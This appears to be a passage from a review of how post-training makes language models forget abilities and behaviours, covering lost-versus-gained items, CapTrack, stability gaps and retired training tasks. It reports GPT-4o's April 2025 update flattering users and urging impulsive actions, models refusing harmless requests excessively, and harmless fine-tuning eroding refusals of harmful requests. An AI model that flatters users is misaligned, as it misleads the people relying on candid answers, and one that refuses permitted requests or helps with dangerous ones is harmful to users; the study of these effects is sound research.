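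One control is to run the baseline model twice and count the losses between the two runs. Only losses beyond that number can be due to the update. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at random and tested every model at least three times. They also tried a stricter count, in which an item is lost only if the baseline model got it right in both of two runs and the updated model got it wrong in both of two runs. They divided the number of lost items by the number of items on which the two runs of each model agreed. The stricter count correlated strongly with the guess-corrected one across the sub-benchmarks (the subject tests and subtasks that make up the benchmarks), and the overall trends were the same.

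Requiring runs to agree removes many false losses. On a four-option question that both models guess at random, it reduces the chance of a false loss from 19% to 3.5%. It does not remove losses caused by a change in which answer letter the model prefers, because those repeat in every run. A strong correlation between two measures does not establish the size of the loss, because they can rank the tests in the same order while one is always too high.

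### What post-training changed

The main study by Harmon and colleagues covers nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after some form of post-training. The researchers sorted the tests' sub-benchmarks, about 100 in all, into groups such as logic, mathematics and liberal arts. They call a loss of less than 10% of the items low, 10% to 20% moderate, and more than 20% high. The table gives the range of overall results, with the guessing correction applied to multiple-choice tests.

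| Training step | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4 to 12.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4 to 21.4 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3 to 28.8 | 1.4 to 9.7 |

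Most of the losses are low or moderate. Harmon and colleagues conclude that sequential training does not always cause catastrophic forgetting, although the earlier studies of language models they collected mostly found high forgetting. They tested released models that people use, which represent real practice better than most laboratory experiments do. In the third row, four of the five models lost less than 10%. The fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, lost 21.4%, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

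The last row has the widest range, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explains it. OpenMath2, trained on a large set of mathematics problems, lost 28.8% of the items, while OpenThinker2, trained on a broader mix, lost 2.9%. Across the reasoning models, narrow training data was associated with larger losses, but supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference. Because the finished models differ in many ways, these comparisons suggest causes but don't isolate them. The researchers also tried to undo the losses by averaging the weights of the earlier and later models, which helped slightly in one case and did serious damage in others.

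The comparison between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, its version with further pretraining on code, shows most clearly what the ordinary measure misses. The figures are for the models with 7 billion weights, in per cent of items:

| Group of tests | Lost | Gained | Gained minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 9.0 | 13.8 | +4.8 |
| Logic | 9.5 | 9.7 | +0.2 |
| Knowledge | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Language | 8.4 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
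| Culture | 10.9 | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Free-form mathematics | 7.1 | 4.9 | −2.2 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 7.4 | 3.2 | −4.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 | 2.2 | −4.8 |
| All tests | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 |

The usual measure of forgetting is the fall in accuracy, or zero if accuracy rose. It would show no forgetting in logic, although the model lost nearly a tenth of the items. It would show most of the liberal arts loss, because there were few gains to offset it, even though the model lost fewer items there than in logic.

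Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The small standard deviations between runs (0.2 points for the logic losses) do not rule this out, because chance flips occur at a steady rate and would produce nearly the same share every time. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that its last round of training seems to have left almost unchanged, provides better evidence. It lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4%. If all the questions had four options and the model guessed afresh each time, an unchanged model of that strength would have shown a corrected loss of about 3%. Real models therefore seem to repeat their guesses more often than independent guessing would predict. A weaker model such as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B has to guess on more questions, so its share of false losses may be higher, but the INTELLECT-2 result makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole 7.6%.

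The labels "low" and "moderate" can also understate a loss, because they are based on the share of all items lost, not the share of items the baseline model had solved. Qwen2.5 7B solved only 12.8% of the free-form mathematics problems. Losing 7.1% of all the problems counts as low, but it means that the updated model failed more than half of those the baseline model had solved. The baseline model probably solved many of these only some of the time. Harmon and colleagues publish the maximum possible loss beside each result, so readers can easily check for such cases.

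They also point out that a model may still have the knowledge needed for an item counted as lost. In an early test without examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder often put its answers inside program code, where the scoring software could not find them. Adding a few examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting.

### Solutions that come and go during training

Items can also change between correct and incorrect during training, even when the task stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) tracked individual training examples and counted each change from correct to incorrect as a forgetting event. Networks forgot some examples repeatedly and others never, and different types of network often forgot the same examples.

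Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same turnover in language models trained on reasoning. One model, Still-1.5B, solved 48.3% of a set of olympiad problems before fine-tuning and 48.4% after it, but 8.6% of the set were problems it had solved before and now failed. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of problems lost ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% across the 13 models.

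The loss counts are not corrected for guessing, which matters for GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice benchmark of the three. Still-1.5B's accuracy on it went from 35.4% to 34.8%, but the model got 17.2% of the questions wrong after previously answering them correctly. By Harmon and colleagues' formula, chance accounts for 14 of those 17 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tested eight checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. These made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions, according to their definition and results table, although their abstract describes the figures as shares of the final errors. The highest value comes from a model whose final accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 25.3%, about what guessing gives on four options. A system that guessed at random at all eight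 checkpoints would score 65% on this measure. The MATH-500 values, which range from 6.4% to 29.8%, are better evidence because the model has to write out its answer.

### Scattered and concentrated losses

The company with the customer records tested its model on 20,000 items, and the update lost 180 missing-record items and gained 180 items of other kinds. Suppose the test suite consists of 100 kinds of request with 200 items each, and compare that update with one that does no particular damage:

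| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lost items | 180 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) |
| Gained items | 180 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) |
| Change in accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Kinds of request with lost items | 90 | 1 |
| Most items lost in one kind | 2 of 200 | 180 of 200 |

Users will hardly notice a difference in the first case, but in the second the model has almost stopped reporting that a record is missing. The number of lost items is the same in both cases, and it would not look unusual. If results flip as often as they did in the greedy reruns of the school mathematics problems, rerunning the same model on 20,000 items will lose between 120 and 230 of them. Significance tests that use only the totals of lost and gained items cannot distinguish the two cases either.

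Harmon and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, a model that learned to reason from another model's worked solutions, lost 9.3% of all items and gained 15.4%, so it improved overall and its forgetting counts as low. But it lost 29.0% of the items in the culture group and gained only 2.8%. That group has only two subtasks, one on sport and one on recommending films, so the loss is weak evidence about culture in general and may come largely from one subtask.

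Compression can also concentrate losses in particular classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half the weights of an image classifier, and its average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%. They trained 30 networks with this compression and 30 without it to separate lasting changes from chance. In 170 of the 1,000 image classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. About 50 classes would pass their threshold by chance, so at least 100 of the changes were probably real. Some of these classes improved relative to the average, but the declines were larger than the gains. Human reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the most affected images, compared with 9% of other images, which is a reason to read lost items before treating them as damage.

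How concentrated a loss looks also depends on how the tester sorts the items. Suppose the 180 lost items are 60 requests for missing customer records, 60 for missing contract clauses and 60 for functions that do not exist. If the suite has 2,000 items each on customer service, law and programming, sorting by subject shows a 3% loss in each area, which could pass for ordinary turnover. The lost items form one group only if someone has labelled the items by whether the requested thing exists, or reads the lost items afterwards and groups them that way.

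## Behaviours that accuracy benchmarks do not ask about

When no test item covers a behaviour, its weight w in the average is zero, so losing it changes the mean by w × d = 0, however large the fall d. If the company with the customer records had never written its 200 missing-record items, the same collapse would not show in the other 19,800 results. Counting lost and gained items would not reveal it either, because no item would test the behaviour.

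Most benchmarks check only whether an answer is correct. They do not measure many other behaviours, such as how long the answer is, whether the model still follows an instruction from two messages earlier, or whether it refuses a dangerous request. Researchers who study forgetting have tended to use these same benchmarks. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models against a list of 14 kinds of ability and behaviour. Nine tested knowledge, but none tested tool use, citations, the style of answers or consistency over several turns of a conversation.

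### What a model can do, will do and how it does it

Thede and colleagues extend the word forgetting to any systematic drift from the baseline model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. They sort what a model does into three groups:

| Group | Meaning | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when the prompt is ideal | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, faithfulness to sources, robustness to rewording, new topics and other languages |
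| WILL | What the model does by default | Whether it answers at all, how much it covers, length, hedging, formatting |
| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Constraints, output formats, tools, commitments from earlier turns, long documents, citations |

A request for a five-point summary of a contract, with page numbers, involves all three groups. Finding the important clauses belongs to CAN, explaining the legal terms without being asked belongs to WILL, and giving exactly five points with the right page numbers belongs to HOW.

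CAN and WILL correspond roughly to capabilities and propensities. The third group, HOW, separates failures of execution from gaps in knowledge, which are easy to confuse in accuracy tests. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder had a HOW failure when it put answers inside program code, although this looked like lost knowledge.

### The CapTrack experiments

Thede and colleagues started from seven released chat models (three Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma) with 4 to 80 billion weights. They trained each model further for legal work and, separately, for medical work, using instruction tuning, preference optimisation, or both in sequence. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request. Instruction tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the new field, and preference optimisation used 126,000 pairs, 40% of them from the field. The rest of the data was general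 material, which they included to protect what the models could already do.

The retention suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and computes 52 metrics on about 19,300 items. The listed benchmark samples add up to 14,541, and reworded and reformatted copies of the same questions probably make up the difference. For 14 of the metrics, GPT-4o-mini judges narrow questions, such as whether a source supports a particular claim, and a fixed rule combines its verdicts into a score. When the researchers tried other judges, the measured changes varied with a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points.

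Every result is a relative change:

relative change = (new score − baseline score) / baseline score

A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major and more than 20% as catastrophic.

The largest model, Qwen 3 80B Next, is the best example of a hidden loss. After legal training, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Its multilingual robustness, which the suite measures with mathematics problems and reading questions in other languages, fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only knowledge and instruction following in English would have seen a slight improvement and learned of the loss from users abroad. The two benchmarks missed this loss of accuracy only because they did not test the affected languages.

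The default behaviours changed more than anything else in some models. The table shows the relative changes, in per cent, after instruction tuning on legal data, averaged within each model family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3 | −11.3 | stable |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Attempts to answer an incomplete request | −17.5 | −54.9 | stable |
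| Share of the relevant points covered | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Verbosity | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Accuracy tests would have caught some of these losses. Gemma's score for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3%, mostly in mathematics and programming, which alone should have worried a developer. Llama's knowledge score fell by only 4.3%, a much weaker warning, even though the Llama models became far terser, broke more instructions and lost 16.6% on keeping commitments over several turns. Model size did not predict which models would change most, except that smaller models lost more of their accuracy in citing sources.

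The largest drop in the table, Gemma's −54.9%, is also the hardest to interpret. The test normally gives the model a long text with a question at the end, but Thede and colleagues cut off the last 100 tokens, which removes the question. They write that a good response recognises that the question is missing, and neither invents an answer nor refuses. But they score how often the model attempts to respond rather than refusing. A model can therefore get full marks by guessing at a question and answering it, and may get none if it declines to guess.

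The fall shows that Gemma's behaviour changed drastically, but not that it got worse. The company with the customer records might welcome such a change, because its own model answers without the information it needs. Only reading the responses could show whether the Gemma models had become more careful or had started refusing for no good reason.

### Instruction tuning and preference optimisation

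Averaged over the whole suite, instruction tuning did much more damage than preference optimisation. The usual form of preference optimisation, which Thede and colleagues used, is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

where p(better) and p(worse) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the baseline model, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more than the baseline did. Once the difference is large, σ is close to 1 and further change brings almost no reward, so training has little reason to move the model further.

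Instruction tuning has no such reference point. It raises the probability of every token in the sample answers, so the model learns their length and layout as well as their content. This probably explains why the answers in the experiments became shorter and more similar in length.

In the main experiments, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was five times higher for instruction tuning than for DPO, which could have explained the difference. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of training samples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −12.7% for instruction tuning and −2.7% for DPO, close to DPO's earlier −2.4%. The training objective, together with the kind of data it requires, seems to matter more than these settings.

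In the main experiments, the seven models improved on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with instruction tuning. These results do not support the explanation that DPO did less damage because it taught the models less.

The small average for DPO also hides larger losses. After DPO on legal data, the Llama models' reasoning fell by only 1.2%, but their refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. Multilingual robustness fell by about 9% in the affected families. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning in the *TMS* experiments, showed a similar pattern in a small trial with three models, with an average loss of about 4% and larger drops for Llama in following instructions and producing valid formats.

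Applying DPO after instruction tuning reversed some of the losses. Llama's drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant points rose from 14.1% below the baseline to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues warn that such a recovery may be superficial, because padding an answer can also raise its coverage.

The legal content was not the main cause of the losses. When the researchers replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of general training data, some behaviours, such as coverage, declined less, while others, such as refusal of unsafe requests, declined more. A developer therefore can't skip the check just because the new data is broad.

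### Relative changes and broad headings

A relative change depends on the starting score. A model that falls from 80% to 70% has lost 12.5% of its score, which CapTrack calls major, while one that falls from 20% to 10% has lost 50%, which it calls catastrophic, even though both lost the same number of test items. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high baseline scores look more stable, and it may explain part of the difference between families.

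In an extreme example of the effect from their own results, Gemma 4B improved by 349.8% at classifying statements in biomedical texts into four types after instruction tuning on medical data. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline must have been about 22% or less, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally likely types. The model may have failed at first to answer in the required format, in which case much of the gain would have little to do with medicine.

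Relative changes can also make a serious loss look small, especially when failures are rare. CapTrack reports faithfulness to a source as 1 minus the share of unsupported claims. If that share rises from 4% to 8%, faithfulness falls from 96% to 92%, a relative change of −4.2%. This would count as minor in the suite, although readers would see twice as many unsupported claims. Reporting the baseline score, the new score and the number of items avoids both problems, because readers can then calculate whichever change they care about.

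Another objection is that CapTrack's three groups may also hide narrow losses, the fault it criticises in overall averages. Thede and colleagues show that models with an average change near zero often lost a great deal in one group, and that the group results differ significantly from the overall average (p < 0.01). This is a good reason not to average all the benchmarks together. But almost any division of a varied suite would produce groups that differ from its average, so the test does not establish that these three groups are the right ones or that they are narrow enough.

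Their closer look at individual headings suggests that many are not. Under citations, the models still cited sources and formatted references correctly, but more of the references pointed to the wrong place. Averaging these measures under one heading dilutes the loss. Under tool use, most of the losses were in a test with several connected steps, while performance on single calls was mostly stable.

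CapTrack would also miss a change in how a model handles missing customer records. It tests whether a model stays faithful to a text and whether it attempts an incomplete request. Handling a missing record resembles both tasks, but none of CapTrack's 28 benchmarks clearly tests what the model does when a complete and sensible request concerns something that does not exist. CapTrack is a useful inventory of things that can change, but a developer still has to turn its headings into probes for particular behaviours.

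### When drift is harm

CapTrack counts every fall in verbosity as forgetting, even though a law firm may have trained the model to give shorter answers. Thede and colleagues agree that not all the drift they measure is harmful. Short answers may suit a professional but disappoint someone who wants an explanation, and more refusals may reflect either caution or unhelpfulness.

The shorter Llama and Gemma answers also covered 14% to 19% fewer of the relevant points, so the training seems to have removed content along with padding.

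A test with patients' questions from the online forum AskDocs gave a similar result. The judge compared each medically trained model's answer with the baseline model's, without knowing which was which. After instruction tuning, all seven models lost more than half of these comparisons, and the best won 42%. The two Gemma models and the smaller Llama won 9% to 14%. All seven had become more accurate at classifying statements in biomedical texts, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the training made every model better at medicine.

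A language model used as the judge in that comparison may rate longer answers higher just because they are longer. The comparison is still more informative than word counts, because it measures something a patient might want. Whether drift is harmful depends on what the model is for, and a developer should decide which direction would be bad before seeing the results. For many default behaviours, both directions can be bad. For example, a model may answer too readily or refuse too readily, and a score that penalises only one of these faults will count a shift towards the other as progress.

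### Refusal after harmless training

Researchers have studied the loss of one default behaviour, refusing dangerous requests, more than any other. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that training an aligned model further on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) confirms this finding in two models trained on mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. It treats the effect as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as an earlier task and the harmless data as a later one.

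Safety may even be easier to lose than other abilities. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports that models trained on two tasks in sequence forgot more of the first task when it concerned safety than when it concerned general ability. However, the pairs also differed in form, and the one safety task that required free conversation was forgotten less than those in question-and-answer form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety.

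Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders. After each stage they sent the model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. After the last stage they also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table compares the models before this training and after all three stages, averaged over the available orders.

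| Score (%, except for code) | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score | 9.8 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 52.8 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 52.1 | 68.7 | 5.8 | 33.5 |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 35.8 | 66.3 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-hard | 13.0 | 4.0 | 72.4 | 12.3 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

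After learning to write code, Llama was nearly six times as likely to give a harmful answer on HarmBench. In one task order, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 30.4% after the first stage, stayed there after the second and reached 43.3% after the third. The final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across task orders, but was above the baseline in every order for both models.

Llama also refused fewer harmless requests after training, with its refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard falling from 72% to 12%. That would be an improvement on its own, but the model had become less inclined to refuse in general, so it also answered dangerous requests more often. A single refusal rate over both kinds of request would not distinguish the improvement from the harm.

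Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried replay with 500 stored examples, training on written refusals and helpful answers, holding the model's output probabilities close to those of the baseline model, or doing both. Mistral's final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. Its rate of harmful answers in three of the orders ranged from 1% with the written examples to 70% without replay, and its refusal of harmless OR-Bench-hard requests ranged from 66% to 4%. A developer could not have used the code score to detect these differences.

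Matching the baseline's probabilities kept both refusals of harmful requests and excessive refusals near their original rates. Llama gave few harmful answers (4.9% on HarmBench) but still refused excessively. Mistral gave 46.7% harmful answers, only slightly below its baseline. This method would score well for both models on a retention suite that measures distance from the baseline, although neither baseline was a good standard for both kinds of refusal.

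Safety training offers limited protection against losing refusals in later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained two safety-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B further on school mathematics and tested them with 520 harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in one version and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the other, which the researchers had safety-tuned with their own method for making safety last.

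These experiments provide little evidence about general ability, because any training is meant to raise the score on its new task. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more direct contrast in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where harmless training raised the share of unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7% but reduced accuracy on a science test by only about 10%. The two figures appear to come from separate versions of a model, one trained for safety and one for science, so they compare kinds of ability rather than scores of a single system. Whether the training erased refusal or only disengaged it is a separate question.

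*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for a single, much larger model. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London further trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B to change its values, and named the result Snowdon-1.0-Large.

| Score (%) | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 |
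| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial testing (outside the average) | 95.9 | 78.8 |

Chen and colleagues list the last three scores under safety and values. The overall average weights 24 benchmarks equally, so the fall in robustness lowered it by 1.0 point and the rise in political neutrality raised it by 1.4. Adversarial testing has no weight in the average. If it had counted equally, the average would have fallen from 74.0 to 73.9 instead of rising by more than half a point.

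The developers had a fair reason for the omission. They did not think they could test proprietary models on equal terms, because hidden safeguards probably protect those systems. They also print the score in the same table. Thomson-1.0-Large, the main model of their report, scored 93.4% on adversarial testing. Still, anyone who ranked the models by the overall average would have preferred Snowdon to the model it came from.

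The problem also occurs in image generators. *SPQR* (2025) found that after harmless further training, these models often kept or improved their picture quality but again produced harmful images that the original safety training had suppressed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

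The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In hands-on tests, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly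 flagged sycophancy.

No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of that work a condition for release. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the evaluation results were good, despite vague unease among testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

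The offline tests seem to have given sycophancy a weight of zero. The A/B test may have given it a positive weight, because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more flattering model will score higher on such a test, and adding more users would only have made the wrong result more certain.

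In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to add an optional early test phase for users and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The announcement alone does not show how well these changes worked.

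The case rests on OpenAI's own description of one product update, without published scores for the versions before and after. It illustrates how a review can miss a change in behaviour, but it can't show how often that happens. OpenAI reported a rise in flattery, and calling this a loss means interpreting it as a loss of candour, with the earlier version more often telling users that they were wrong. That interpretation is plausible, but flattery can increase without candour decreasing, because a model can praise a business plan warmly and still point out the mistake in its budget.

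## When a loss is measured, and what counts as a collapse

Even a probe for the right behaviour will miss a loss if nobody runs it at the right time. Suppose the company with the customer records runs its missing-record probe before and after a week of training, and the model passes 95% of the items both times. The pass rate could still have dropped to 5% midweek. The company could also miss a lasting loss if it stopped running the probe after the model had passed it several times.

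A temporary loss does no harm if the company releases only the finished model. It matters if the model serves customers while it learns, because they get invented records until the pass rate recovers. It also matters if the company stops training early or releases a copy saved during training, since the released model may not have recovered the behaviour yet.

### Losses that recover

Researchers in continual learning usually test a model at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every update to the weights instead. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks often fell sharply as soon as a new task began and then partly recovered, which they called the **stability gap**. They defined two measures to detect it:

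minimum accuracy = mean over earlier tasks of the lowest accuracy in any test since the model finished learning that task

windowed forgetting = mean over tasks of the largest fall from an earlier to a later test within any w consecutive tests

Suppose a task scores 80, 78, 40, 55, 70 and 76 in six consecutive tests. The first and last scores differ by only 4 points, but the lowest score is 40 and the largest fall between consecutive tests is 38 points. If the scores are instead 80, 76, 72, 68, 64 and 60, the largest fall is 4 points between consecutive tests and 20 points across all six. Comparing the largest fall within a short window of tests to the largest within a long one separates sudden losses from gradual ones. The window's length is counted in tests rather than updates, so results are not comparable if the tests were run at different frequencies.

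In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each, with replay of stored images from earlier tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but its minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so accuracy on the typical earlier task had dropped to almost zero at some point. These dips occurred even though the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the highest final average.

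Testing frequency mattered more on an easier benchmark of handwritten digits. Minimum accuracy was 73.0% when the network was tested after every update, 77.4% when it was tested every ten updates and 91.3% when it was tested every hundred. In another experiment, the network learned digits at three angles in turn. Increasing the step between angles from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1 points.

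Minimum accuracy is an average over tasks, so it can hide a drop to zero on one task out of twenty. Like average forgetting, both minimum accuracy and windowed forgetting also exaggerate losses when the test sets are small. On the digits, windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 27.8 points with 100 test images per task and 20.8 with the full test sets. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) objects that these measures compare a model only with its own best performance and therefore cannot rank training methods. This is a fair criticism of windowed forgetting, since a model that never learned a task shows no forgetting on it, but it doesn't apply to minimum accuracy, which is an absolute score.

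De Lange and colleagues attribute the dip to how replay works. Training follows a weighted sum of two gradients, one that reduces errors on the new task and one that reduces errors on the stored examples. When a new task begins, the model already fits the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the first updates come almost entirely from the new task's gradient. As errors on the stored examples grow, so does their gradient, and the model relearns what it had lost.

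Other work has found contributing causes in the training procedure. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the largest dips with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier updates. These optimisers overshoot when the task changes, and resetting their momentum at that point often helped. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the gap by giving new examples little weight at first and gradually increasing it.

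The dip can also make a loss look deeper than it is. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) measured the dip as a share of the accuracy before the new task. With 100 image classes split into five tasks, it averaged 54%. They then bypassed the network's final layer, which picks a class from the network's internal representation of an image, and instead assigned each image to the class with the most similar average representation. The dip shrank to 14%, or to 24% when they computed the averages for old classes from stored examples alone. Much of the information needed to recognise the old classes was therefore still in the network. They tested only after each full pass through the training data, so they may have missed the shortest dips.

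The same pattern occurs outside image classification. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) found it in reinforcement learning agents in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that language models trained further on medical text first got worse at medical tasks and then improved, while their perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have seen continuous progress, and could have stopped training while the model was still worse at medical tasks than the original.

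### Tasks that have left training

Frequent testing does not help if it covers only the tasks still in training. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to fix software bugs. They started with 7,500 tasks, and the model attempted each sampled task eight times. If all eight attempts succeeded, they retired the task and never used or checked it again during training. This saves computing time, because a task that the model always solves teaches it little.

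As the easy tasks leave, the remaining ones become harder on average, so the mean reward on them falls even if the model has not got worse. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by counting every retired task as solved:

adjusted reward = [m + (D − m) · r] / D

Here D is the number of tasks at the start, m is the number retired so far, and r is the mean reward on the rest. At step 450, the smaller model had retired 48% of its tasks and its mean reward on the others was 0.258, which gives an adjusted reward of 0.614. The retired tasks contributed 0.48 of that, although nobody had rechecked them.

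Between steps 250 and 450, the smaller model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a separate test of bug fixing, fell by 8.6 points from its peak of 64.2%, while the adjusted reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. Liu and colleagues therefore retested the retired tasks directly. From each of three datasets, they drew 300 tasks that had been retired by step 350. The model attempted each task four times with its weights from step 350 and four times with its weights from step 500. The table gives the mean reward.

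| Dataset | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The test at step 350 shows that most of these tasks did not retire through luck. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so some tasks may have retired that way. If most had, their scores at step 350 would have been well below 0.95. The smaller model had mastered these tasks, and then lost 10 to 12 points on them in 150 steps.

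The adjusted reward could not show the loss because it counted these tasks as scoring 1 at both steps. They made up 44% of the original 7,500 tasks, so the adjusted reward overstated the mean over all tasks by about 2 points at step 350 and about 7 at step 500. Periodically retesting a small random sample of retired tasks would have revealed the drop.

Some of the new failures concerned the form of the output. An attempt ended early if the model produced a malformed command or a reply that broke off midway, and it then scored −1 instead of the usual 0 for a failure. On R2E-Gym, these early exits rose from 3 to 28 of 1,200 attempts. If no other attempts received the penalty, the pass rate fell by 8 points, from about 95.5% to 87.4%. Early exits account for 2 of those points. In the other 6, the model produced valid output but did not fix the bug. (The penalty accounts for the remaining 2 points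 of the fall in reward.)

Most of the loss therefore did not come from malformed output. However, the 6 points do not measure lost knowledge alone, because an attempt with valid output can also fail by running out of turns. Liu and colleagues suggest replaying retired tasks to restore knowledge, and training on format or shortening the attempts to deal with malformed output.

The larger model retired nearly as many tasks and lost almost nothing, so retirement alone does not explain the loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain so much while it learns the remaining tasks, but each model was run only once, so this is still a guess. The smaller model also got worse on SWE-bench Verified, so it may have deteriorated generally rather than forgotten the retired tasks specifically.

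### Half the baseline, judged by four rules

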